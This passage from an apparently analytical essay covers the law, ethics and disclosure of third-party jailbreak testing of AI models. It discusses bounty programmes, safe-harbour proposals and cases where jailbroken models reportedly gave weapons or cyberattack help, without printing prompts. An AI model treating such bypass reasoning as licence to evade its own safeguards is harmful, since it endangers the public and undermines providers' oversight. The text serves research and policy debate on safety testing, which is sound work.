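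The British test therefore gives a provider more grounds for argument than *Van Buren* does. The provider could argue that it consents in its terms to ordinary prompts but not to jailbreaks, and that a tester who had read the terms knew this. The tester could reply that the provider consented to access to the model, and that a rule about what to type concerns how people use it. The 1999 case is not a close match, because the employee opened separate accounts that she had no permission to see, whereas a jailbreaker normally reaches only the model. No British court appears to have decided between these arguments for a chat model.

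The Act has no defence for research in the public interest. Prosecutors in England and Wales have to consider whether a case is in the public interest before they bring it, but a tester has no right to be spared prosecution on that ground. British security companies have campaigned for years for a defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards.

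A defence of this kind would help AI testers only if its wording covered them. A law that protected people who look for "vulnerabilities" would leave open, as the US policy does, whether a model's tendency to give biased or dangerous answers counts as one. It might also require testers to stop once they found a flaw. That would suit someone checking a single weakness in a website, but measuring an attack success rate takes hundreds of attempts after the first success.

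### Output that is illegal to create

The clearest example of illegal output is sexual imagery of children. US federal law forbids producing or possessing it, including computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child, and makes no general exception for testing AI models. In the UK, making an indecent image of a child is an offence, and the law treats a realistic computer-generated image like a photograph. A person accused of possessing such an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but the exceptions for making one are much narrower and are mainly for criminal investigations and the courts.

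A tester who asks an image generator for such a picture, to see whether it will refuse, therefore risks committing a serious offence if it produces one. Reporting the result to the developer would not undo the offence. A developer can't solve the problem by inviting outsiders to test, because it has no power to waive the criminal law.

The UK government proposed an exception in November 2025, through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse imagery. It would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government argued that developers could not safely check their models before release if checking them was a crime.

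The exception would apply only to authorised people working under conditions that the government sets. An independent researcher without authorisation would have no protection, even if they thought the test was important. Public jailbreak collections are therefore unsuitable for testing this category on models that can make images. A tester can still use lawful requests to check whether a template defeats the model's other safeguards, and leave the illegal category to authorised organisations.

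Testing a model that produces only text is less risky, but it can still break the law. In England and Wales, it is an offence to possess written advice on how to abuse children sexually, though people with a legitimate reason have a defence. A tester who saves every reply, as a careful experiment normally requires, could store such material without reading it.

Requests about explosives and weapons could also lead to an offence in the UK, where the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it illegal to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act gives academic research and journalism as examples. A university researcher with an approved plan and secure storage would be well placed to use this defence. A hobbyist who ran the same tests at home could still argue that testing a model's safety was a reasonable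 excuse, but could not rely on either example.

The purpose of the test matters for malware too. The Computer Misuse Act forbids making a program intending it to be used to commit an offence under the Act, or supplying one believing it is likely to be used that way. A tester who gets a model to write malware, checks the code on an isolated computer and deletes it has no such intention. Passing the code to strangers would be much harder to defend.

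## Testing with permission, under a safe harbour, or without either

Testing is authorised when a provider has agreed to it in advance, usually for a particular person, model and purpose. A legal safe harbour is a commitment or rule that protects good-faith testers from legal action, and a technical safe harbour is a commitment not to suspend or restrict their accounts. A provider can offer any one of these without the others.

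Suppose a provider's safety team emails a researcher to approve a week of jailbreak tests, and on the second night the company's automated monitoring closes her account. She has permission but no technical safe harbour, so the company hasn't promised to restore her account before the week ends. She also has no legal safe harbour if she goes beyond the approved test, for example by trying a jailbreak on a second model.

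Anthropic offers a legal safe harbour but not a technical one in its public bounty programme for security flaws. Under the rules of 7 May 2026, it won't take legal action against people who look for such flaws in good faith and report them properly, but it makes no promise about their accounts.

A tester could also have a technical safe harbour without a legal one. A provider might exempt a university laboratory's account from automatic suspension because its staff know the laboratory's work, but leave the ban on jailbreaking in the contract. The laboratory could then keep testing, but the provider could still sue it.

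### What the providers offer

OpenAI opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Much of it concerns AI agents. For example, a researcher can report hostile text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of ways to evade account bans.

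Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and the company can take a specific step to fix it. A jailbreak that makes the model rude, or gets it to repeat what a search engine would find, doesn't qualify. OpenAI decides these exceptions case by case, so a tester can't treat a possible reward as permission to test.

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks in a separate programme on biology. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten test questions without setting off moderation. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions. The two rounds therefore set different standards for a universal jailbreak, and neither matches the 75 per cent threshold that Timm and colleagues used.

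OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into a continuing private programme in July 2026 and raised the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, the agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications, so participants could not publish even a success rate without OpenAI's consent.

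Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also concentrates on universal jailbreaks for biology and pays up to $35,000 for each new one. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the current classifiers, and may use it only for authorised red-teaming. This prevents account suspensions better than an email would, because Anthropic knows that all traffic to that copy comes from invited testers.

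The confidentiality terms let Anthropic decide what the public learns from participants' work. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever they submit, with no time limit.

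Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is more open, since anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement. The company invited researchers to send in potential jailbreaks, which implies some permission to look for them. But the announcement includes no promise about lawsuits or accounts and states no limit on the number of attempts. Someone who plans to run a whole collection should ask about all three first.

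| Programme | Jailbreaks accepted | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | None, apart from case-by-case exceptions | Members of the public | The announcement mentions no agreement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Approved applicants | Requires an agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks, mainly for biology | Approved applicants | Requires an agreement, which also covers fixed jailbreaks |
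| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | Requires no agreement |
| Anthropic's security bounty | None, but Anthropic takes reports by email | Security researchers who follow its rules | Researchers wait for written confirmation before disclosing a flaw |

OpenAI also runs a network of outside red-teamers. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI vets the members, commissions each project and chooses who works on it. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Members have permission to test, but they are not third-party testers because they work under OpenAI's direction. Governments may get access that the public doesn't. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities.

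Researcher-access schemes typically give accepted applicants free or cheaper use of an API, and sometimes deeper access to the model. API credits don't in themselves lift the ban on jailbreaking, so an applicant who plans to use jailbreaks should say so in the application and ask for a written exemption.

Google and Meta have built their bounties around security too. When Google opened a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the products' own feedback tools. Meta's bounty had a similar emphasis in 2024, according to a comparison of company policies that the Knight First Amendment Institute published that year. SpaceXAI has a channel for reports, but that alone does not give testers a safe harbour. Testers of Gemini, Meta's models or Grok need to check whether the company's current rules include one.

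### The proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues made the best-known proposal for a safe harbour in March 2024. The 23 authors included AI researchers, security specialists and lawyers, and several of them had tested companies' models themselves. They compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere on researcher access, security bounties, legal protection and the enforcement of account rules.

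Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The legal safe harbours that did exist mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to an account. They might have protected a researcher from a lawsuit for finding a way into someone else's chat history, but not for getting the same chatbot to write hate speech.

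OpenAI and Cohere went somewhat further. OpenAI added "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Cohere allowed people to stress-test and attack its API if they disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Anthropic still reserves that right in its 2026 security policy, although it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the rules.

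The paper also describes how uncertainty affects research, based on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Some researchers delayed projects until others had gone first. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or studied milder problems than the ones that worried them most. Applicants seemed more likely to get into OpenAI's programmes if they knew an employee, and those without connections sometimes heard nothing. Longpre and colleagues admit that the sample left out people who had given up on such research.

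They asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to threaten or sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. It would:

- make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act;
- treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws;
- waive any conflicting terms for the purposes of the research;
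- make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith if someone else brought a legal action.

The waiver matters because a promise covering only the two statutes would still let the company sue for breach of contract. None of the promises commits the company to pay the researcher's legal costs. In the March abstract, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed "indemnifying" research, a word that usually implies such payments. In the abstract of the conference version, *Position* (2024), they proposed "protecting" it, which fits the promises better.

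The technical safe harbour is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. The company would not use possible harm to its interests as a reason to limit research. It would run an access programme with independent and timely review, provide a transparent process for appealing restrictions, and reinstate accounts it had penalised by mistake. "Reasonable efforts" allows for errors by automated monitoring, so a researcher could still lose access for a while.

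In return, researchers would have to test only systems within the policy's scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users' experience. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

Under the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose, a company would judge a researcher's conduct after the test, but could not be the only judge. They call this the most important condition. They limit the proposal to civil claims because a company can't give permission to commit a crime. For content that is illegal to produce, they ask governments to write clear guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own.

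Deciding whom to exempt from account enforcement is harder. One option in the paper is for companies to let trusted universities, public bodies or charities approve researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so a company could trace any misuse to that organisation. The University of Michigan has acted as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The other option is to review cases after a suspension, using published criteria and preferably an independent reviewer. Approval in advance suits large planned studies, while an appeal can help someone who is suspended unexpectedly.

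### What companies and regulators have adopted since

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) argued that companies had acted unevenly on their July 2023 White House commitment to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

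In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that companies can adopt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's charging policy did not necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance and decided that the industry should act without waiting for it.

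Companies that adopt the commitment agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it and support researchers if third parties sue them. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. This comes close to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. An exemption might help a researcher appeal against a suspension, but the published summary includes no promise to keep accounts open.

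HackerOne's safe harbour explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. HackerOne agrees with Longpre and colleagues that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. It says that if the company and researcher disagree, they should look to established practice, and that the company should not withdraw protection retroactively.

The commitment applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a customer-service assistant built on Claude, the bank can authorise tests of its own instructions, data and filters. But it can't waive Anthropic's terms, and a jailbreak sent to the assistant also reaches Anthropic's model, so a tester protected from action by the bank would still be at risk of action by Anthropic.

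Adoption also doesn't change which systems and findings are in a programme's scope, so a company can display HackerOne's safe harbour badge and still pay nothing for jailbreaks. Help Net Security named no adopters in its launch coverage. In May 2026, the AI safe harbour field was empty in the HackerOne entry for Anthropic's security bounty, which suggests Anthropic had not adopted the safe harbour for that programme.

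In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for companies whose models pose systemic risks, roughly meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs describe the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not conclusive proof.

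Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must evaluate their models themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate them. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the drafters considered dropping the requirement for outside evaluation but kept it in the final version. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

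The Code's rules on monitoring after release are closer to a safe harbour. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models and publish the criteria for choosing them. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

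This combines authorised testing with both kinds of safe harbour and allows publication that the biology bounties forbid. But it protects only the evaluators a company has selected, not a student who runs a public collection without applying. Its reach also depends on which companies sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

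### Does the argument for a safe harbour work?

The policy argument has four premises:

1. The public needs reliable evidence of how well the safeguards on widely used models work.
2. Providers and the testers they choose can't supply enough of this evidence.
3. The threat of a suspension or lawsuit stops outsiders from supplying the rest.
4. A safe harbour would remove the threat at an acceptable cost.

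If all four claims are true, providers should offer a safe harbour. The first is hard to dispute, since millions of people use these models and the companies themselves describe severe risks from misuse.

The second premise rests partly on independence. A provider has a financial interest in a good result, and the bounty agreements let it keep a bad one private. But an authorised tester can publish bad results if the agreement allows it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models in cooperation with the companies and has still said publicly that it jailbroke every system it tested. A government body is in a better position than a graduate student to insist on the right to publish.

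A better reason to accept the premise is that companies' own programs leave gaps in coverage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's invitation-only bounties concentrate on biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in any of the four models it tested. It found hundreds for other subjects on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so similar biology bounties at xAI and Google would have missed the main problem. Outsiders also think of tests that a company's staff might not, such as translating requests into languages that were scarce in the model's training data.

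There is less evidence for the third premise. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal conversations, and they write that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The Copyright Office looked for a project abandoned because of section 1201 and found none, though it was not asking about suspensions. Researchers have also continued to publish a lot of work on jailbreaks. A random survey of AI researchers, including those who have never tested a commercial model, would give a much better estimate of how many projects the threat has stopped.

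The threat probably still deters some people more than others. A student whose thesis depends on the same account has more to lose than someone at a well-funded testing company. Attackers may have the least to lose, because they can open another account under a false name. The Knight First Amendment Institute post raises the concern that this leaves honest researchers unable to study weaknesses that criminals already exploit.

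### Abusers, lookalikes and dangerous output

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. One objection is that a safe harbour would give abusers an excuse. Someone a provider catches making malware could claim they were testing the filters.

The proposed conditions deal with much of this, because they deny protection to anyone who never reports a flaw or who uses the malware. An abuser could still send in a report once the company started asking questions, but requiring testers to register their plans before they start would make this harder. Even without registration, a provider gives up little by offering a legal safe harbour, because providers rarely sue the people who misuse their models and would keep their right to sue anyone who acted in bad faith. Criminal law would also still apply.

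A provider gives up more by granting a technical safe harbour, because closing accounts is its main defence against misuse. It has to decide quickly whether to close an account, often before it knows what the user intended, and a tester's messages can be identical to an attacker's. Anthropic has the same problem with ordinary security work, so it designed Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing and bug-bounty work along with attacks until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

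A provider can't just take testers at their word. Suppose its monitoring flags 10,000 accounts for jailbreaks, and 100 of them belong to researchers. If all the researchers ask for an exemption, and 2 per cent of the other 9,900 users falsely claim to be researchers, the provider receives 298 requests, of which 198 (about two-thirds) are false.

Suppose an independent reviewer checks each request and accepts 90 per cent of the genuine ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. The provider would exempt 90 researchers and about 10 impostors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the impostors could do. They would be a small problem if they could only make a chatbot insult them, but even one could be a very large problem if given repeated attempts to get help making a biological weapon.

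Review can also leave out some testers. Universities can vouch for their own staff, but most of the people who shared the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection were amateurs who posted only once. If companies worked with only a few partners, or avoided critical ones, the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues complain about would continue. An appeals process open to everyone would help, though a tester might wait weeks for a decision.

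Opponents can also object that more testing means more copies of dangerous output. If 200 testers each extracted instructions for a nerve agent and saved the replies, the instructions could leak from any of their computers. The duties that Longpre and colleagues list protect privacy and the running of the service, and delay the release of details about the flaw, but they don't limit how much harmful material a tester may produce or keep. The proposed safe harbours would cover every kind of output that a usage policy forbids.

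This objection supports narrowing the safe harbour rather than abandoning it. A provider could promise not to sue anyone who tested in good faith, and protect the accounts of researchers approved by an independent body. For tests involving weapons that could kill many people, it could require prior permission and use a monitored copy of the model, as Anthropic does. The agreements for those tests would need to let participants publish overall results, or the public would learn little from them. With these limits, the fourth premise is plausible, and the case for a legal safe harbour is stronger than the case for a broad technical one.

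### When permission is refused or ignored

Most providers have not agreed to a safe harbour, so some testers will have to choose between breaking the terms of service and dropping the test. This ethical choice concerns only breach of contract. The lack of a safe harbour does not excuse a crime, and a tester who might be breaking a statute needs a lawyer's advice.

The tester agreed to the terms, which is a reason to keep to them. The provider also pays for the computers and may have good safety reasons for its rules. If everyone who thought their research was important ignored the ban, the provider's monitoring would produce far more false alarms.

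But the tester had no chance to negotiate, and the ban lets a company veto criticism of its own product. The people whom an unsafe model might harm never agreed to that veto. Society already accepts some tests that the subject would refuse. In the United States, civil rights groups send Black and white testers to ask about the same flat to find out whether the landlord treats them differently. They don't tell him it is a test, because asking for his consent would defeat the purpose. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester whom an agent had lied to could sue, even though she never meant to rent.

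The comparison with housing tests only partly supports unannounced testing. A provider that knows about a test in advance could treat the tester's account differently, which is a reason for some secrecy. But a successful jailbreak may produce something dangerous, whereas a housing test produces only an answer about a flat.

A refusal and a failure to reply also carry different weight. If a provider explains that the proposed requests are too hazardous, or offers a supervised alternative, the tester has a reason to change the plan. A refusal made because the results might embarrass the company deserves much less respect. A provider that doesn't reply has not consented, but if the tester has described the plan, waited a reasonable time and written again, the provider can't fairly complain that it had no chance to suggest a safer method.

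The test must also be necessary. Someone who wants to know whether a type of jailbreak works at all can often use an open-weight model whose licence permits it. Breaking a provider's terms is easier to justify when no authorised programme would let the tester publish the results and the question is about the provider's live service, such as whether a flaw the company claims to have fixed can still be exploited.

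Even then, the justification depends on several limits.

The tester should choose the least dangerous requests that can answer the research question, stop once there is enough evidence and delete data the analysis no longer needs. In its security policy, Anthropic asks researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. One successful jailbreak may be enough to prove that, but measuring a success rate takes many more attempts. A tester can reduce the danger by using requests whose answers are already in textbooks, but the results may not carry over to more dangerous requests, which a provider may guard more carefully.

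A jailbreak test shouldn't harm real people, for example by sending a fraudulent email to a stranger, creating a sexual image of a real person or breaking into a working website. The provider's consent wouldn't make these acts acceptable. If the model can act through tools, the tester should give it invented data and an isolated computer. A test that can't avoid involving members of the public should go ahead only with their consent.

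Testers should use an account in their own name that nobody else depends on, and accept that the provider may close it. Using a borrowed account or a stolen key would make someone else bear the consequences. Using a false identity makes a tester harder to tell from an attacker and leaves the provider with nobody to contact about the flaw.

University ethics review boards mainly protect human subjects, so a board may decide that a test involving only a model is outside its remit. The tester still needs a review by someone who has no stake in the result and can block the test. Before the first attempt, that person should see a plan that covers the requests, the maximum number of successes to collect, the storage arrangements and the conditions for stopping. Independent testers without an institution could ask an experienced security researcher to do this.

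A journalist who gets no reply from a provider and then tests one supposedly fixed jailbreak with five low-risk requests could meet all these conditions. A laboratory that sends thousands of requests about biological weapons after the provider refuses permission probably couldn't, even if its leaderboard would be useful to the public, because one leaked answer might do more harm than the leaderboard could prevent.

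Harder cases lie between them. Suppose a tester suspects that a popular model gives detailed help with explosives, and the company has ignored two messages. A handful of attempts might be justified if they are reviewed and the results are stored securely, because users are already exposed to the risk. If those attempts succeed, the tester has enough evidence to warn the company. Getting a more precise success rate is a poor reason to extract a hundred more sets of instructions.

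## Reporting, publishing or withholding a working jailbreak

A tester who finds a working jailbreak can report it only to the provider, report it to the provider and publish it after a fix or an agreed time (coordinated disclosure), publish it immediately, or tell nobody. The choice affects who is at risk and for how long, and whether the jailbreak will still be useful for testing.

| Choice | Who gains | Who is at risk, and for how long | Value as a test item |
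|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | The provider, and the public if the provider acts | Anyone an attacker could harm, until the provider fixes the flaw, which may be never | Falls after a fix, which only the tester and the provider can check |
| Coordinated disclosure | The provider, other developers and the public | The same people until the fix or the agreed date, and longer if other models remain vulnerable | Low as a measure of robustness after publication, but anyone can use it to measure decay |
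| Immediate publication | Researchers and the public, but also attackers | The same people, at greater risk until every affected provider responds | Falls quickly, because providers can block the published text |
| Silence | The tester, who keeps an unpublished test item | The same people, until the provider happens to stop the jailbreak | Lasts longest, though every use leaves a copy in the provider's logs |

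Withholding a jailbreak does not stop somebody else from finding it. Suppose the chance that a criminal finds it is 1 per cent a day. If a private report leads to a fix after 30 days, the chance that a criminal finds it before then is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent. After 300 days without a fix, the chance is about 95 per cent. Immediate publication gives criminals the jailbreak on the first day. It does less harm than a slow private report only if publicity makes the provider act much faster and few people misuse the jailbreak before it is fixed.

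Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people more when the model is hard to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's tests, about one in 16 random combinations of public techniques was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so keeping one of them secret would hardly have slowed an attacker. The same search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to AI Frontiers, researchers have found a universal jailbreak that gets it to help with cyberattacks. Such jailbreaks are rare, so an attacker would gain much more from a copy of one.

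Some testers publish immediately because a company has ignored or threatened them. AI Frontiers blames such treatment for an independent researcher's public disclosure of six flaws in Microsoft's software. It also cites a warning from Anthropic that, without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone malicious who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

Publishing a jailbreak immediately is easiest to defend when attackers are already using it, because secrecy then protects little and users need the warning. It is also reasonable when the worst likely result is a rude reply. If few people know of a jailbreak that gives real help with weapons, the tester should normally report it privately first and propose a publication date.

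### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where a flaw is usually in one company's product. The company writes a patch, checks that it stops the attack and sends it to customers.

One jailbreak may work on several companies' models even though the models share no code. When a flaw such as Log4Shell affects many software products, companies can search their products for the faulty component. With a jailbreak, the only sure way to find out whether a model is vulnerable is to try it, and a tester who tries it on five services may break five sets of terms. If the tester tells one company and publishes the jailbreak after that company's fix, attackers can use it on the other four. A bounty's confidentiality terms may leave it unclear whether the tester is allowed to warn the other companies.

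Software engineers can often fix a bug by removing the faulty code, but a provider that retrains a filter may only lower a jailbreak's success rate. If the rate for a single try falls from 90 to 6 per cent, an attacker who makes ten independent tries still has a 46 per cent chance of at least one success. The tester and the provider therefore need to agree on what counts as a fix, preferably with a test that includes reworded copies of the jailbreak and repeated tries. Some jailbreaks may have no quick fix. Under its draft severity scale, Anthropic can raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch.

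A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. It can improve later versions and any service it runs, but people with the old files can keep using them and can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. Delaying publication of a jailbreak may give companies that host the model time to add filters, but it won't make the downloaded copies safer. The best time to report a flaw in an open-weight model is therefore before the developer releases the weights.

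### How much to publish

A tester can publish a success rate, a class of technique, the full prompt or the harmful output, and the risks differ greatly.

Testers can publish success rates or jailbreak counts to show that a model is weak without revealing how to exploit it. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers can use these counts to compare the models, but can't reconstruct a jailbreak from them. Such figures still give attackers some help. FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model can move to another, and attackers can use its ranking to choose which one to try.

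Naming a class of technique, such as role-play or ciphers, lets other developers check their own models and gives attackers little help if the class is already well known. Explaining how to combine several known techniques is riskier, because the combination may be the only new part of the jailbreak.

Publishing the full prompt lets other researchers repeat the exact test, but it also lets anyone use the jailbreak. Delaying publication reduces this risk by giving providers time to fix their models. Delay doesn't make harmful output safer to publish, because correct weapon instructions still work after the model is fixed. Readers rarely need to see such output. An expert can grade it, and the tester can publish the grade with a general description of the contents.

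Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave propose a similar limit in AI Frontiers. They say confidentiality agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the vulnerability is fixed or a set period has passed.

A tester who withholds a prompt can publish its cryptographic hash on the day of the report, so that they can prove later that they had the prompt by then. The hash doesn't prove that the prompt worked, so someone independent should also see the test log.

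### Claude Fable 5 and the export-control order

In June 2026, reports of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's commercial chat model. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials learned within days of the model's public release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic did not immediately take the model offline and patch it, so the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using it. In response, Anthropic cut off all public access.

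All of this had happened by 26 June, when CNAS published its analysis. Anthropic had restored access worldwide by the time it published its draft severity scale in July.

Descriptions of the jailbreak's severity differ. CNAS writes that it apparently let the researchers extract information useful for cyberattacks, while AI Frontiers calls it an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". Both could be right, since a jailbreak that works on only one kind of task may still help substantially with that task. Settling the dispute would require knowing whether the researchers got anything from Fable 5 that other tools couldn't have given them, and neither description includes that information.

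Someone who gets past Anthropic's safety margin may obtain only harmless help that the company would have preferred to allow. A jailbreak would be much more serious if it let Fable 5 find software flaws that other widely available models can't find, which Anthropic also tries to prevent. A short report to an official might describe both jailbreaks as bypassing the cyber safeguards.

The order ended any misuse through the public service within days, sooner than the 90 days that researchers often agree to wait. But every other user also lost the model, including people who used it to defend their own systems. Anyone who brings a jailbreak to a government should therefore include evidence of what it makes possible beyond existing tools, and should also disclose their employer's interests. Amazon sells access to Claude but also develops competing models, so an independent check of its researchers'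 findings would have been useful.

Anthropic later opened its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. AI Frontiers attributes this openness to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Its evidence is that Anthropic still imposes much stricter rules on people who find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons.

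### Mindgard and Moonshot AI

Mindgard, an AI security testing company, said that in July 2026 it had jailbroken two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the jailbroken models discussed bioweapons and assassinations and could offer recommendations and further ideas. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings internally and discussing them with Mindgard. It also said it welcomed outside testing.

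Moonshot's statement does not make clear whether the discussions began before Mindgard's findings became public. If Mindgard had reported the findings to Moonshot, waited a reasonable time and heard nothing, it would have had a strong reason to publish. If Moonshot first learned of them from the press, it had no chance to protect its users beforehand.

Mindgard did not establish whether the information about weapons or assassinations would work, so its findings are evidence that the models' refusals failed, but not that the models gave an attacker anything usable. Mindgard also said that a jailbroken K2.6 might let hackers run code on computers connected to the model and reach the internet from there. This second problem is closer to an ordinary software flaw. Moonshot could restrict those computers on its own service without retraining the model.

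Moonshot had little time to change Kimi K3 before releasing its weights. It launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and US government bodies. Moonshot then released the full weights under a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. During those 11 days, Moonshot could have responded to a report of a serious flaw by postponing the release or training the model further. After the release, it could protect only its own service and future versions.

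The licence won't stop a criminal who already has the files. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so hardly anyone could run it at home, but a criminal could rent the necessary computers. Companies that host the model or build products on it at least learn from a public warning that they may need their own filters.

### Barton-Cooper's report to xAI

xAI excludes problems with the model from its bounty programme and tells people to email its safety team about them. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, did so in October 2025. He sent screenshots of several harmful replies to his universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence of clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He writes in AI Frontiers that he received only an automated response.

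This is Barton-Cooper's account, and xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without replying. But a tester who gets no reply can't easily find out. Each new attempt could produce dangerous instructions again, and if the jailbreak no longer works, the cause might be a new model rather than the report.

He waited about ten months, then described the episode publicly without revealing the method. This put pressure on the company at little risk to the public, though readers have to take his word that the jailbreak was serious. Publishing the prompt would have given readers better evidence, but it could also have helped attackers get the same instructions.

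Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may leave reports unanswered because they fear lawsuits. A written record of a known danger could later help someone prove the company was negligent. However, ignoring an email protects a company poorly, since the reporter still has a copy. A company that was warned and did nothing may also look worse in court than one that investigated.

They also tried Google's feedback tools, which Google prefers to a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. They could label a reply as unsafe with the thumbs-down button, but received no acknowledgement and had no way to track the report. A separate form for legal complaints had a question about why the content was unlawful in the user's country and a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool had a place to describe the jailbreak method, so a report would cover a single bad reply and not the template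 that could produce hundreds.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Companies may disagree with testers about how severe a jailbreak is, even when they listen to them. FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, but Gleave writes in AI Frontiers that these developers dispute its severity ratings and set the timetable for fixes themselves. A common severity scale would at least let the two sides argue about the same questions.

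Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, meaning how many different attack tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
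- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

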